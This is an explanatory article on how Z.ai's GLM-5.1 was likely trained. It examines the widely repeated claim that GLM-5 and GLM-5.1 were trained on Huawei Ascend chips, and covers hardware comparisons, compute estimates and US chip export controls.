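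Z.ai illustrates the intended behavior with a task in which GLM-5.1 made a database search faster. Around the 90th round, the model switched from scanning every entry to searching only clusters of similar ones, according to *Z.ai Gears GLM-5.1 for Long-Running Agentic Work*. Around the 240th, it introduced a two-stage search. Z.ai calls the result a "staircase pattern", with small improvements between the large steps. After each change of method, the search missed more correct results until the model fixed it. The example shows what the new weights can do, but not which part of the training produced the ability.

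GLM-5.1 was probably trained by much the same method as GLM-5. Z.ai's page for the series, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, calls slime the reinforcement learning framework "used by the GLM team". *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article on GLM-5.2, reports that earlier GLM models, which would include GLM-5.1, learned through GRPO. The starting point is less certain. Z.ai may have continued from the finished GLM-5, or gone back to the base model and repeated the post-training with new data.

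The most informative clue is the "process-quality evaluation framework" in Z.ai's release notes, which may have scored the steps of a task separately. In GLM-5's agentic RL, all the model's tokens in a rollout share the same advantage. In Z.ai's longest demonstration, GLM-5.1 built a Linux-style desktop in eight hours, taking more than 1,200 steps. Under GLM-5's method, if the desktop turned out well, a useless experiment at step 700 would get as much credit as a good decision at step 300. Separate scores would address this and fit the goal of teaching a model to abandon a failing approach.

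GLM-5.1 must also have had some way to shorten its history during that task. A window of 202,752 tokens divided among 1,200 steps leaves about 169 tokens per step, too few for the code, tool results and reasoning. The software around the model probably removed or summarized older material, as Z.ai did with GLM-5's search results. Whether GLM-5.1 was trained with its history shortened in this way is unknown.

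Unsloth's *GLM-5.1*, a guide to running the model locally, lists improvements in how the software shows the model its tools, restores the model's earlier reasoning, and presents messages from tools. These changes to the session format matter in long sessions with preserved thinking, and Z.ai may have trained the new weights on the revised format.

In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Z.ai also lists problems the training did not solve, including staying consistent over thousands of tool calls and abandoning unproductive approaches sooner. It considers self-assessment the area most in need of progress. In the database task, the model could measure speed after each change, but no single number shows whether a desktop is complete, consistent and pleasant to use.

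## Was GLM-5.1 trained on Huawei Ascend chips?

Z.ai probably did not train GLM-5.1 on Huawei Ascend chips. It has not disclosed which chips it used to train GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, and its documents mention Ascend chips only as hardware for running the models. Many websites nevertheless claim that it trained on Ascend. The most detailed version of the claim is that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips with Huawei's MindSpore software and no Nvidia hardware. People cite this as evidence that US export controls have failed to stop China from building leading AI models.

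### How the claim spread

The claim appeared online in the days before GLM-5 launched on 11 February 2026, in *GLM-5*, a developer guide by Rui Dai, an engineer at the software company Verdent. Dai described how Z.ai had trained GLM-Image, an image-generation model, on Ascend chips, then wrote: "Now they're scaling that to a 100,000-chip cluster for GLM-5." The guide gives no source for the cluster. It lists the chips under "what we know for certain based on Zhipu AI's official announcements", but the same list includes an estimated release date and an "expected" context window. It also gives the number of active parameters as 44 billion; the correct figure is about 40 billion.

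That mistake makes it possible to trace the claim from page to page. An apparently unofficial website about the model, also titled *GLM-5*, gives the same 44 billion figure and adds MindSpore to the claim, again without a source. It still describes the release of the weights as expected later in the quarter. Feedbagel's *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*, an entry on a site that collects links, reproduces almost the same description of the model from yet another site. On 22 February the website Intelligibberish published an article, *GLM-5*, that gives the correct total of 744 billion parameters but the wrong 44 billion active ones, and identifies the chips as 910Bs.

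| Page | Date in 2026 | Chips | Parameters, total and active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent's guide | Before 11 February | 100,000 Ascend chips | 745 billion, 44 billion |
| Unofficial GLM-5 site | Mid-February | Ascend, with MindSpore | 745 billion, 44 billion |
| Machine Herald | 16 February | Ascend, with MindSpore | 744 billion, 40 billion |
| Intelligibberish | 22 February | 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, with MindSpore | 744 billion, 44 billion |

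Pages that share an unusual error probably copied from one another or from a common source, so their agreement about the chips is weak evidence, even if there are many of them.

The chip number 910B may also have come from GLM-Image, which Z.ai trained on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers. Those servers contain 910B chips, whereas Dai's guide discusses the newer 910C.

Some pages cite a source for the claim, but the citations don't lead back to Z.ai or Huawei. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose article lists the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 in its byline, credited the claim to the websites WinBuzzer and Digital Applied and said its significance depended on independent confirmation. But a later copy of Digital Applied's page calls the training hardware "unconfirmed" and attributes the Ascend claim to "third-party reports". Either Digital Applied corrected its page or Machine Herald misread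 it. An article on Hugging Face, *GLM-5*, credits the claim to Reuters, including the use of MindSpore and the absence of Nvidia hardware, but the Reuters report contains neither detail.

Later accounts repeated the claim without the doubts. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* opens by presenting the 100,000 processors as fact and adds that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made them. Lushbinary's *GLM-5 Developer Guide*, published on 7 April 2026, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.1, calls GLM-5 "the first frontier model built without NVIDIA".

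The claim about GLM-5 was easy to extend to GLM-5.1 because the two models share a technical report and almost certainly a base model. But it covers only the training they have in common. Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 further, possibly on different chips, so the claim that it trained GLM-5.1 "entirely" on Ascend needs evidence for both the shared training and the later training.

### What Reuters reported

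People most often cite a sentence from Reuters' launch-day report. It describes GLM-5 as "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", and names Huawei's Ascend along with products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Reuters attributed this to a company statement.

The wording is confusing because nobody develops a model just by running it. Some readers took "for inference" to describe the chips' original purpose, and concluded that Z.ai had used inference chips for training. Others took the sentence to mean that Z.ai had prepared the model to run on these chips.

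Other news organizations described the same launch more clearly:

| Outlet | Description of GLM-5 and Chinese chips |
|---|---|
| Caixin Global (2026) | "Completed deep inference adaptation" with Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon |
| Digitimes | "Highly compatible" with the chips of seven Chinese makers |
| The Decoder | Runs on Nvidia's chips and on Chinese ones, the latter with "reasonable throughput" |

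All three descriptions are about running the model. The number of manufacturers also suggests that the chips are for running the model rather than training it. Developers can make a model run on seven kinds of chip by writing software for each, and any one kind can then run the model alone. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to work in step on a single set of parameters, so there would be little reason to combine products from four companies, each with its own software.

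A third reading would make the sentence literally true. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating rollouts, which is inference. If Z.ai had used Ascend chips for this, it would have "developed" GLM-5 with chips "for inference" while training the weights on other hardware. But neither Reuters nor the technical report mentions this, and the simpler explanation is that a reporter oversimplified a press release about compatibility.

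### What Z.ai published

According to SemiAnalysis' profile *GLM-5.1*, Z.ai's launch post lists the seven makers' chips as supported hardware. The profile covers the model's design and test results in detail but doesn't name the training hardware. The *GLM-5* model card mentions Ascend in its deployment instructions, after the commands for starting the model with vLLM and SGLang.

The phrase most favorable to the claim is in the introduction to the *GLM-5* report, which describes GLM-5 as "full-stack adapted to Chinese GPU ecosystems" from "the first day". This most likely means the day of release rather than the first day of training, because the next sentence describes the work as optimization from low-level routines up to "inference frameworks" on all seven platforms. The report's later chapter on Chinese chips is also about inference.

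The report's section on training infrastructure doesn't name a chip. It refers throughout to GPUs, the usual word for Nvidia's AI chips, but Z.ai evidently uses "GPU" for any AI chip. The report counts Ascend among the "Chinese GPU ecosystems", although Huawei calls its chips NPUs. The word therefore doesn't support some readers' inference that Z.ai used Nvidia's chips.

Training a model of this size on Ascend would have been a major engineering result. When China Telecom and Huawei trained a smaller language model on Ascend in 2026, they adjusted its architecture to suit the chips, which are strong in overall computing power but weaker in vector operations (Chi and Xu, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, 2026). Z.ai's report explains how the company saved memory and shortened waiting times during training, but describes no comparable work for Ascend. The omission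 could have commercial reasons, but it is odd in a report that presents adaptation to Chinese chips as one of the model's main technical contributions.

### Clues in the software

The best technical evidence is a failure that the *GLM-5* report describes. GLM-5's reinforcement learning collapsed when fast, non-deterministic routines selected the tokens for sparse attention, and one of those routines used CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

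Z.ai could only have observed this by running reinforcement learning with the CUDA routine. Ascend chips don't run CUDA code; developers have to rewrite it for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. So Z.ai almost certainly ran at least some of GLM-5's reinforcement learning, even if only experiments, on Nvidia chips. Some other Chinese chips can run converted CUDA code, but using them wouldn't support the claim about Ascend.

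The claim could still be true. Z.ai chose PyTorch's standard function, `torch.topk`, which Ascend can run through an adapter. It could have found the problem on a small Nvidia system and done the final run on Ascend. The passage also covers only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which chips Z.ai used for the 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training and mid-training. Companies can run these stages on different hardware from reinforcement learning because the weights can be transferred as files.

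Z.ai's choice of framework is stronger evidence against the use of MindSpore than against the use of Ascend chips. Slime, Z.ai's "unified post-training infrastructure" for GLM-5, combines Nvidia's Megatron with SGLang, and both use PyTorch rather than MindSpore. Huawei maintains versions of common PyTorch tools for its chips, so a developer could in principle run such software on Ascend. The widely repeated claim that Z.ai trained the whole model with MindSpore is wrong about post-training, and the report doesn't name the framework used for pre-training.

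The number format used for rollouts is a weaker clue. Slime's servers can generate text with FP8, an 8-bit format that Nvidia's H100 and H800 process directly. Huawei presented FP8 support as new in the later Ascend 950, which implies that the 910B lacks it. A 910B could still store FP8 weights and convert them to 16-bit numbers before calculating, with little or no gain in speed. Even if Z.ai generated all its rollouts on Nvidia chips for this reason, it could have adjusted the weights on other chips.

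Z.ai's reason for giving GLM-5 fewer attention heads seems to be only weak evidence for the claim. Z.ai said that DeepSeek's number, which suited Nvidia's H800, was wrong for "other hardware". That hardware could have been Ascend or the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H800 but reads memory slightly faster, so it benefits especially from a design with less arithmetic per byte. The change also reduced the computation needed only for text generation, not for training.

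| Clue | Stage it concerns | What it suggests | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA selection routine | Reinforcement learning | Nvidia chips for at least some runs | The final run used a portable routine |
| Slime, Megatron and SGLang | Post-training | No MindSpore | Versions of PyTorch tools exist for Ascend |
| FP8 rollouts | Reinforcement learning | Nvidia chips for generating text | Training may have used other chips |
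| Remark about the H800 | Inference | Design for some other chip | The H20 fits at least as well as Ascend |

### GLM-Image

The claim has some plausibility because Z.ai had just done something similar on a smaller scale. On 14 January 2026, four weeks before GLM-5, it released GLM-Image, trained entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, according to Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026). According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026), Z.ai called it the first leading model of its kind trained this way. Z.ai therefore had access to Ascend chips, staff who could train on them and an interest in showing that such training worked.

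But GLM-Image may also explain how the claim about GLM-5 arose. The phrases "entirely on Ascend" and "with MindSpore" accurately describe how GLM-Image was trained. Dai's guide described GLM-Image's completed training in one sentence and GLM-5's supposed training in the next. Someone reading quickly in February, when GLM-5 was the company's new model, could easily have thought the earlier announcement was about GLM-5.

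*Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai presented the release of GLM-Image as proof that competitive models don't require chips from Nvidia or AMD. GLM-5 would have been much better proof if it had been trained on Ascend chips. It is far larger, it was the company's flagship, and it came out a month after Z.ai's shares began trading, when good news about its supply of chips would have mattered to investors. Yet Z.ai announced only that GLM-5 could run on Ascend. Digital Applied notes the same contrast.

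Z.ai's silence about which chips it used to train GLM-5 is stronger evidence against Huawei Ascend than silence usually is, because the company had publicized a smaller achievement weeks earlier. If it had trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips, it would have had good reason to say nothing, since a company under US sanctions might not want to draw attention to its suppliers.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with the claim. In January 2026, when GLM-Image came out, the South China Morning Post quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that Ascend chips had worked for smaller models such as GLM-Image, but that it was still to be determined how well they would work for training flagship models such as GLM-5. By then Z.ai must have been at or near the end of GLM-5's pre-training, since the finished model came out four weeks later and post-training had to fit in between. If the company had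 just put 28.5 trillion tokens through 100,000 Ascend chips, it would have known how well they worked. The source was anonymous and may not have known everything, but the remark was specifically about training models like GLM-5 on Ascend chips, and it was made before the claim spread.

### Sanctions and the supply of chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. US officials alleged that Z.ai was working with China's military. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing limited Z.ai's access to certain US technologies and suppliers. Intelligibberish attributes the supposed switch to Huawei to the listing and calls the training run "both necessity and proof of concept".

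The listing makes Ascend chips more attractive but not necessary. Chips that Z.ai bought before January 2025 continued to work, and a company can also rent time on chips from a data-center operator.

Z.ai's accounts suggest that it moved toward renting computing power in 2025, when it spent much less on equipment but much more on research. Its capital expenditure fell by 83.8 percent to 74.7 million yuan (about US$10 million) because it changed how it procured computing power, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*, a summary of the company's results. Its research and development spending rose by 44.9 percent to 3.18 billion yuan.

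These figures show that Z.ai can't have bought a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024 or 2025. Its entire capital budget for 2025 would have covered only 747 yuan per chip, or about US$100. The 83.8 percent drop implies a budget of about 461 million yuan in 2024, and the two budgets together come to roughly 5,400 yuan per chip. That is a small fraction of what an AI chip for data centers costs, and it leaves nothing for servers, networks or buildings. Z.ai could have rented such a cluster, but its accounts would look the same if it had rented Nvidia chips.

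Money from Z.ai's stock market listing came too late to change this. The unofficial GLM-5 site says this money sped up the model's development, but the shares began trading on 8 January 2026, and the same site describes GLM-5's training as nearly complete that month.

### Later statements

In July 2026 Z.ai completed a 1-gigawatt-class data center that contains only Chinese AI chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). In August TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Z.ai was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. These reports make it more plausible that Z.ai will train a flagship model on Chinese chips, if it hasn't already. But Z.ai completed the data center five months after it released GLM-5 and three months after GLM-5.1, so the data center isn't evidence of how it trained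 either model.

Later that month, Z.ai said that Chinese chips had handled every request during its public test of GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). This announcement also concerned inference, though readers could easily mistake the headline's phrase "All compute power provided by domestic chips" for a statement about training.

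In June, Shen (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. The article covers five models that were trained on such chips. Its keywords include GLM-Image and four models from other developers, but not GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, which had both been out for at least two months. Z.ai also made GLM-Image, so Shen can't have overlooked the company.

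In a December 2026 article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Chi and Xu celebrate the growing number of models trained on Chinese hardware. They give examples from China Telecom, ByteDance and Meituan, but none from Z.ai. The examples aren't a complete list, but a 744-billion-parameter model trained without Nvidia chips in 2025 would have been among the most impressive they could have chosen.

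### GLM-5.1's additional training

There is less evidence either way about whether Z.ai used Ascend chips for the training that turned GLM-5 into GLM-5.1. That training needed much less computation than pre-training, so fewer chips would have been enough. In August 2025, Z.ai said it would use CANN to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's Ascend cloud service, Tech Wire Asia reported. Z.ai's release notes for GLM-5.1 mention fine-tuning, but the company has not said which GLM models, if any, it fine-tuned on that service.

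Generating rollouts would have been the easiest part of reinforcement learning to move to Ascend. By April 2026 Z.ai had already adapted GLM-5 to run on Ascend, and the same software could have produced attempts at coding tasks for the training engine to learn from. However, using two kinds of chip would have widened the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the rollout and training engines, which Z.ai had worked hard to reduce for GLM-5. Z.ai also had a working system, had tested CUDA routines for it, and had only eight weeks between the releases of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Moving reinforcement learning to new hardware in that time would have been risky, with no obvious benefit unless Z.ai was short of Nvidia chips.

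### How likely it is, and what would settle it

The following estimates are judgments based on this evidence, not the results of a calculation:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5's base model on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips with MindSpore | About 1% |
| Z.ai pre-trained it mostly on Ascend chips, whatever their number or software | About 5% |
| Z.ai did all the additional training for GLM-5.1 on Ascend | About 10% |
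| Z.ai did at least some of that additional training on Ascend, such as generating rollouts | About 25% |

The strongest evidence against pre-training on Ascend is the January remark that the chips' fitness was unproven, along with Z.ai's failure to advertise such an achievement. The CUDA passage is mainly evidence against post-training on Ascend. The third estimate is higher than the second because the job was smaller and Z.ai had announced plans to fine-tune on Ascend. The probability that Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 entirely on Ascend is below 5 percent, because both pre-training and post-training would have to have been done on those chips.

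Nvidia chips are the most likely alternative for pre-training, but this evidence doesn't prove that Z.ai used them. Z.ai hasn't confirmed that either, and it may have used a mixture of chips.

Z.ai could settle the question in a few lines by stating the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use for each stage of training, separately for GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. DeepSeek published the chip type and total hours for its V3 model. Huawei or the data center's operator could also help by naming the model and specifying "pre-training" or "post-training" instead of "support" or "adaptation". China Telecom went further in November 2026, when it livestreamed a training run's control system for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards, according to Chi and Xu.

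## Could a model of this size be trained on Ascend chips, and has one been?

In May 2025, before GLM-5 came out, Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. China Telecom and Meituan have since reported large training runs on Chinese chips. GLM-5.1's size is therefore not a reason to doubt that it was trained on Ascend chips. But these runs took a lot of specialized engineering, and DeepSeek reportedly tried such a run and failed.

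### The 910B and the 910C

An Ascend chip has two main kinds of computing unit. Cube units multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a language model. Vector units do most of the rest, such as softmax and normalization. The newer 910C combines two processor dies, each about as powerful as a 910B, so 8,000 of them are worth roughly 16,000 of the older chip. The following specifications are approximate:

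| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 320 trillion | 750 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Data read from memory per second | 1.6 TB | 3.2 TB | 3.4 TB |

The H800, which Nvidia designed for China, calculates as fast as the H100 in these formats but exchanges data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

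On paper, the 910C is about three-quarters as fast as the H100. Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, puts it at around 60 percent and adds that the chip can't calculate directly in the 8-bit FP8 format. Alderson warns that reliable figures are hard to find. The article lists 96 gigabytes of memory for the 910C, while Huawei's description of its 384-chip system lists 128.

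The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Ascend processors without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips. According to Alderson, manufacturers can't make chips much more advanced than the "7-nanometer" generation without it, and China is unlikely to have it in volume production before 2030. Huawei's next series, the 950, is not much faster.

Training also depends on the links between chips. In a 910B cluster, chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers. Huawei's newer design, the CloudMatrix384 SuperPOD, connects 384 910Cs with fast links. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which need to move a lot of data between chips.

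### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, which passes standard operations to the chip's own software. An adapter can send these operations to Huawei's CANN instead of Nvidia's CUDA. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes this for a model that reads and generates images and was trained entirely on Ascend chips. The developers added one line to redirect the program's CUDA calls, so they didn't have to rewrite each call.

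The line doesn't help with routines written specifically for Nvidia's chips. The image decoder used FlashAttention, a fast attention library that didn't exist on Ascend, and the experts used a routine written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. The developers rebuilt both with Ascend's own routines.

Engineers measure how efficiently a model trains by model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into calculations the model needs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a Shenzhen Loop Area Institute report on further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports 11.67 percent utilization on 910Cs with the publicly available setup. Communication took up 52 percent of the chips' recorded working time, mostly for combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers. Sending tokens to experts took only 8 percent because the SuperPOD has fast links.

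Sparse attention was another problem. It took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, more than the ordinary matrix operations and the experts' operations combined. Those operations kept the Cube units more than 90 percent busy, while sparse attention left the computing units mostly idle because the chip spent its time finding scattered entries and moving them into place. The institute divided the work among the chips differently, coordinated them better with the servers' ordinary processors, and rewrote the slow routines. Utilization rose to 34.22 percent.

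GLM-5 uses a similar form of sparse attention, but Z.ai added it only after mid-training. The model used dense attention in pre-training, which suits Ascend's Cube units much better. If Z.ai had used Ascend throughout, it would have hit this bottleneck mainly while converting the model to sparse attention and in post-training.

### How long would the training take?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GLM-5 that comes to

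6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

A 910B with a peak speed of 320 trillion operations per second performs 96 trillion per second at 30 percent utilization. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 82 days to train a model of this size.

Huawei's measurement of Pangu Ultra MoE allows a better estimate because the model is similar to GLM-5. It has almost the same number of active parameters, about 39 billion by a count from its configuration. It is also a mixture-of-experts model that chooses among 256 experts and uses Multi-head Latent Attention. Huawei chose the design by simulating the 910B, and about 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or 243 per chip. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, work out to about 1,540 tokens per second for each H800.

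The table shows how many days 28.5 trillion tokens would take at each rate, assuming that adding chips speeds up training proportionally:

| Basis of the estimate | 6,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B specification at 30% utilization | 137 | 82 | 8 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before Huawei's improvements | 360 | 216 | 22 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after them | 226 | 136 | 14 |
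| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s | 36 | 21 | 2 |

Huawei also reported 30 percent utilization, but its measured rate is well below the one in the first row. This is probably because the six-operation formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which a utilization figure may include.

Each H800 did about as much training work as six Ascend chips. The H800 is about three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit numbers, which can double that speed. So about 2,000 H800s could have trained GLM-5's base model in roughly the time 12,000 or 13,000 910Bs would need.

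Computing power alone doesn't rule out the claim that Z.ai trained on Ascend. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 198 days apart, and 10,000 910Bs could have finished the pre-training and mid-training in that time if they ran as well as Huawei's own.

The supposed 100,000 chips are harder to explain, because that is ten times as many as Z.ai needed, and a cluster of that size would waste much of its capacity on this job. Huawei spread each copy of its model over 128 chips, with the layers split into 16 consecutive stages. With the same arrangement, 100,000 chips would hold 781 copies of the model. GLM-5's largest batches had 64 million tokens, or about 20 texts of 4,000 tokens for each copy. With so few texts, the stages would be idle much of the time, the last ones at the start of each batch and the first ones at the end. With 10,000 chips, each copy would get about 200 texts, and the stages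 would be idle for a much smaller share of the time.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four hours, and one of 100,000 every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole run until the software replaces the chip and reloads a saved copy of the model.

### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE

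Huawei's first attempt used about 4,000 chips and reached a utilization of 18.9 percent. Its engineers then made several changes:

- They arranged communication so that more of the traffic stayed inside each server, and hid much of the rest behind calculations.
- They gave the pipeline stages more equal amounts of work, which cut the time that chips spent waiting for other stages from 19 to 10 percent.
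- They moved some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory and recomputed others.
- They predicted which experts would be busy and moved experts between chips to even out the load.

Together these raised the number of tokens per chip by 60 percent.

The software for this run was MindSpeed, Huawei's acceleration library, with Nvidia's Megatron, so training a large model on Ascend doesn't require MindSpore.

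Huawei also designed the model around the chip. It simulated about 10,000 configurations and found that wide models with few layers suited Ascend best, because large matrices keep the Cube units busy. One design with 61 layers trained nearly 15 percent faster in the simulation than the same design with 66. The eight best designs had between 61 and 70 layers, and Huawei chose one with 61 layers and 7,680 numbers per token. GLM-5 has 78 layers and 6,144 numbers per token. It would run on Ascend, but it doesn't look designed for training there.

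The paper comes from Huawei, which makes the chips. Huawei had an interest in a good result and had engineers who could rewrite the lowest levels of the software. The paper shows what the developers best equipped to use Ascend could do with it in early 2025, and others could expect worse results.

### DeepSeek's reported failure

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, three months after Huawei's paper, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's sources, the chips caused persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek never completed a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

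The sources were anonymous, so the causes are uncertain. But DeepSeek is very good at this kind of engineering, and its failure suggests that other companies couldn't easily repeat Huawei's success in mid-2025. Z.ai would have been training GLM-5's base model around then or soon afterwards.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Announcements about Chinese chips often don't distinguish between the stages of training. These are the main cases reported up to early December 2026:

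| Model | Developer | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | All training | About 6,000 Ascend |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted version | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Huawei and others | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | All training | 50,000, maker not named |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | Chinese, maker not named |
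| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Pre-training and later stages | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Developers working with Sugon | All training of a small image model | 224 Hygon K100 |

In the DeepSeek case, Shenzhen researchers used Huawei chips to further train a model that DeepSeek had already trained, adapting it for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, took the number of chips from a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The researchers adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is a hard test of memory and communication, but they trained on specialized documents and worked examples, with far less data than pre-training uses. The case doesn't show which chips DeepSeek itself used.

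Small models are an even weaker guide. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-to-image system that used a cluster of fewer than 250 Hygon chips, so it barely faced the problem of keeping thousands of chips synchronized. Even so, adapting the software to the chips took substantial work with the manufacturer's engineers.

Meituan's training run used the most chips. Chi and Xu report that the company finished the full training of LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. If so, clusters of tens of thousands of Chinese chips were workable by then, though not necessarily with Ascend chips or as early as 2025.

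China Telecom has published the most detail about a large training run on Ascend by a company other than Huawei. Its report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), describes a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Both figures are well under half of GLM-5.1's. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which relays Huawei's announcement, confirms the number of chips and the use of MindSpore.

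Like Huawei, China Telecom found that wide models with few layers suit Ascend chips. A design with 45 layers and wider experts trained about 10 percent faster than one with 60 layers. Not splitting the model into pipeline stages added 16.1 percent to training speed.

Small delays slow training more on larger clusters, as another of China Telecom's tests shows. Each server has ordinary processors that prepare data and assign tasks to the AI chips. If background programs hold up one of these processors, its chip starts late, and thousands of others may have to wait for it. The company reserved certain processor cores for training and moved background work elsewhere. This raised speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

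The finished model is competitive on at least some tests. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云鹏, 2026) reports that it scored 96.2 on the agent section of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, compared with 96.6 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. The article also says that only a handful of Chinese models with hundreds of billions of parameters have been pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips and software.

China Telecom is training trillion-parameter models on Ascend. Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November headline that Alibaba's Qwen team was training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company.

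### Z.ai's data center

The 1-gigawatt data center that Z.ai completed in July 2026 could put the company in the same position. According to people familiar with the matter cited in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026), Z.ai will use the site to train and run its GLM models and has bought XCore Sigma, a company whose software helps AI programs run on chips from different makers. Z.ai did not immediately comment. TechNode reported that part of the site was already operating in July and that Z.ai also had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

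A 910C draws about 600 watts, and servers, networks and cooling might double that or more, so the one-gigawatt site could power several hundred thousand of them. The 50,000 or more Chinese chips that Z.ai was reported to be adding in August would need perhaps a tenth of the site's power. If those chips were 910Cs and performed as well per die as Huawei's 910Bs, they could repeat GLM-5's pre-training in about two weeks.

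### What the United States restricts

The dispute over which chips were used to train GLM-5.1 matters because the United States has tried since 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. It restricts both chips and the means of making them, and has changed the rules several times.

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and began to review export applications one by one. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Reuters'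 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licenses. The rule came nine months after GLM-5, so it couldn't have stopped Z.ai from renting Nvidia chips abroad to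 train the model.

Other controls are meant to limit Huawei's ability to make chips. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Alderson suspects the memory controls are why Huawei's 950 series uses two kinds of Chinese-made memory, one slower than the other. A Senate proposal would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

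In May 2025 the Commerce Department also issued guidance on Ascend chips themselves. It warned that using the 910B, 910C or 910D without permission could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The guidance interpreted existing rules and didn't create a new ban. It evidently hasn't stopped Chinese developers, who have openly described training on the 910C in 2026. It could have given Z.ai a reason to keep quiet about any use of Ascend for GLM-5, but the company publicized using Ascend for GLM-Image eight months after the guidance.

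### What an Ascend-trained GLM-5.1 would prove

If Z.ai published records showing that it had trained GLM-5.1 entirely on Ascend chips, critics of US export controls could fairly say that the policy had failed to keep a Chinese company from training a leading open-weights model without Nvidia chips. Those records would be stronger evidence than Pangu Ultra MoE, since Z.ai, unlike Huawei, doesn't make the chips.

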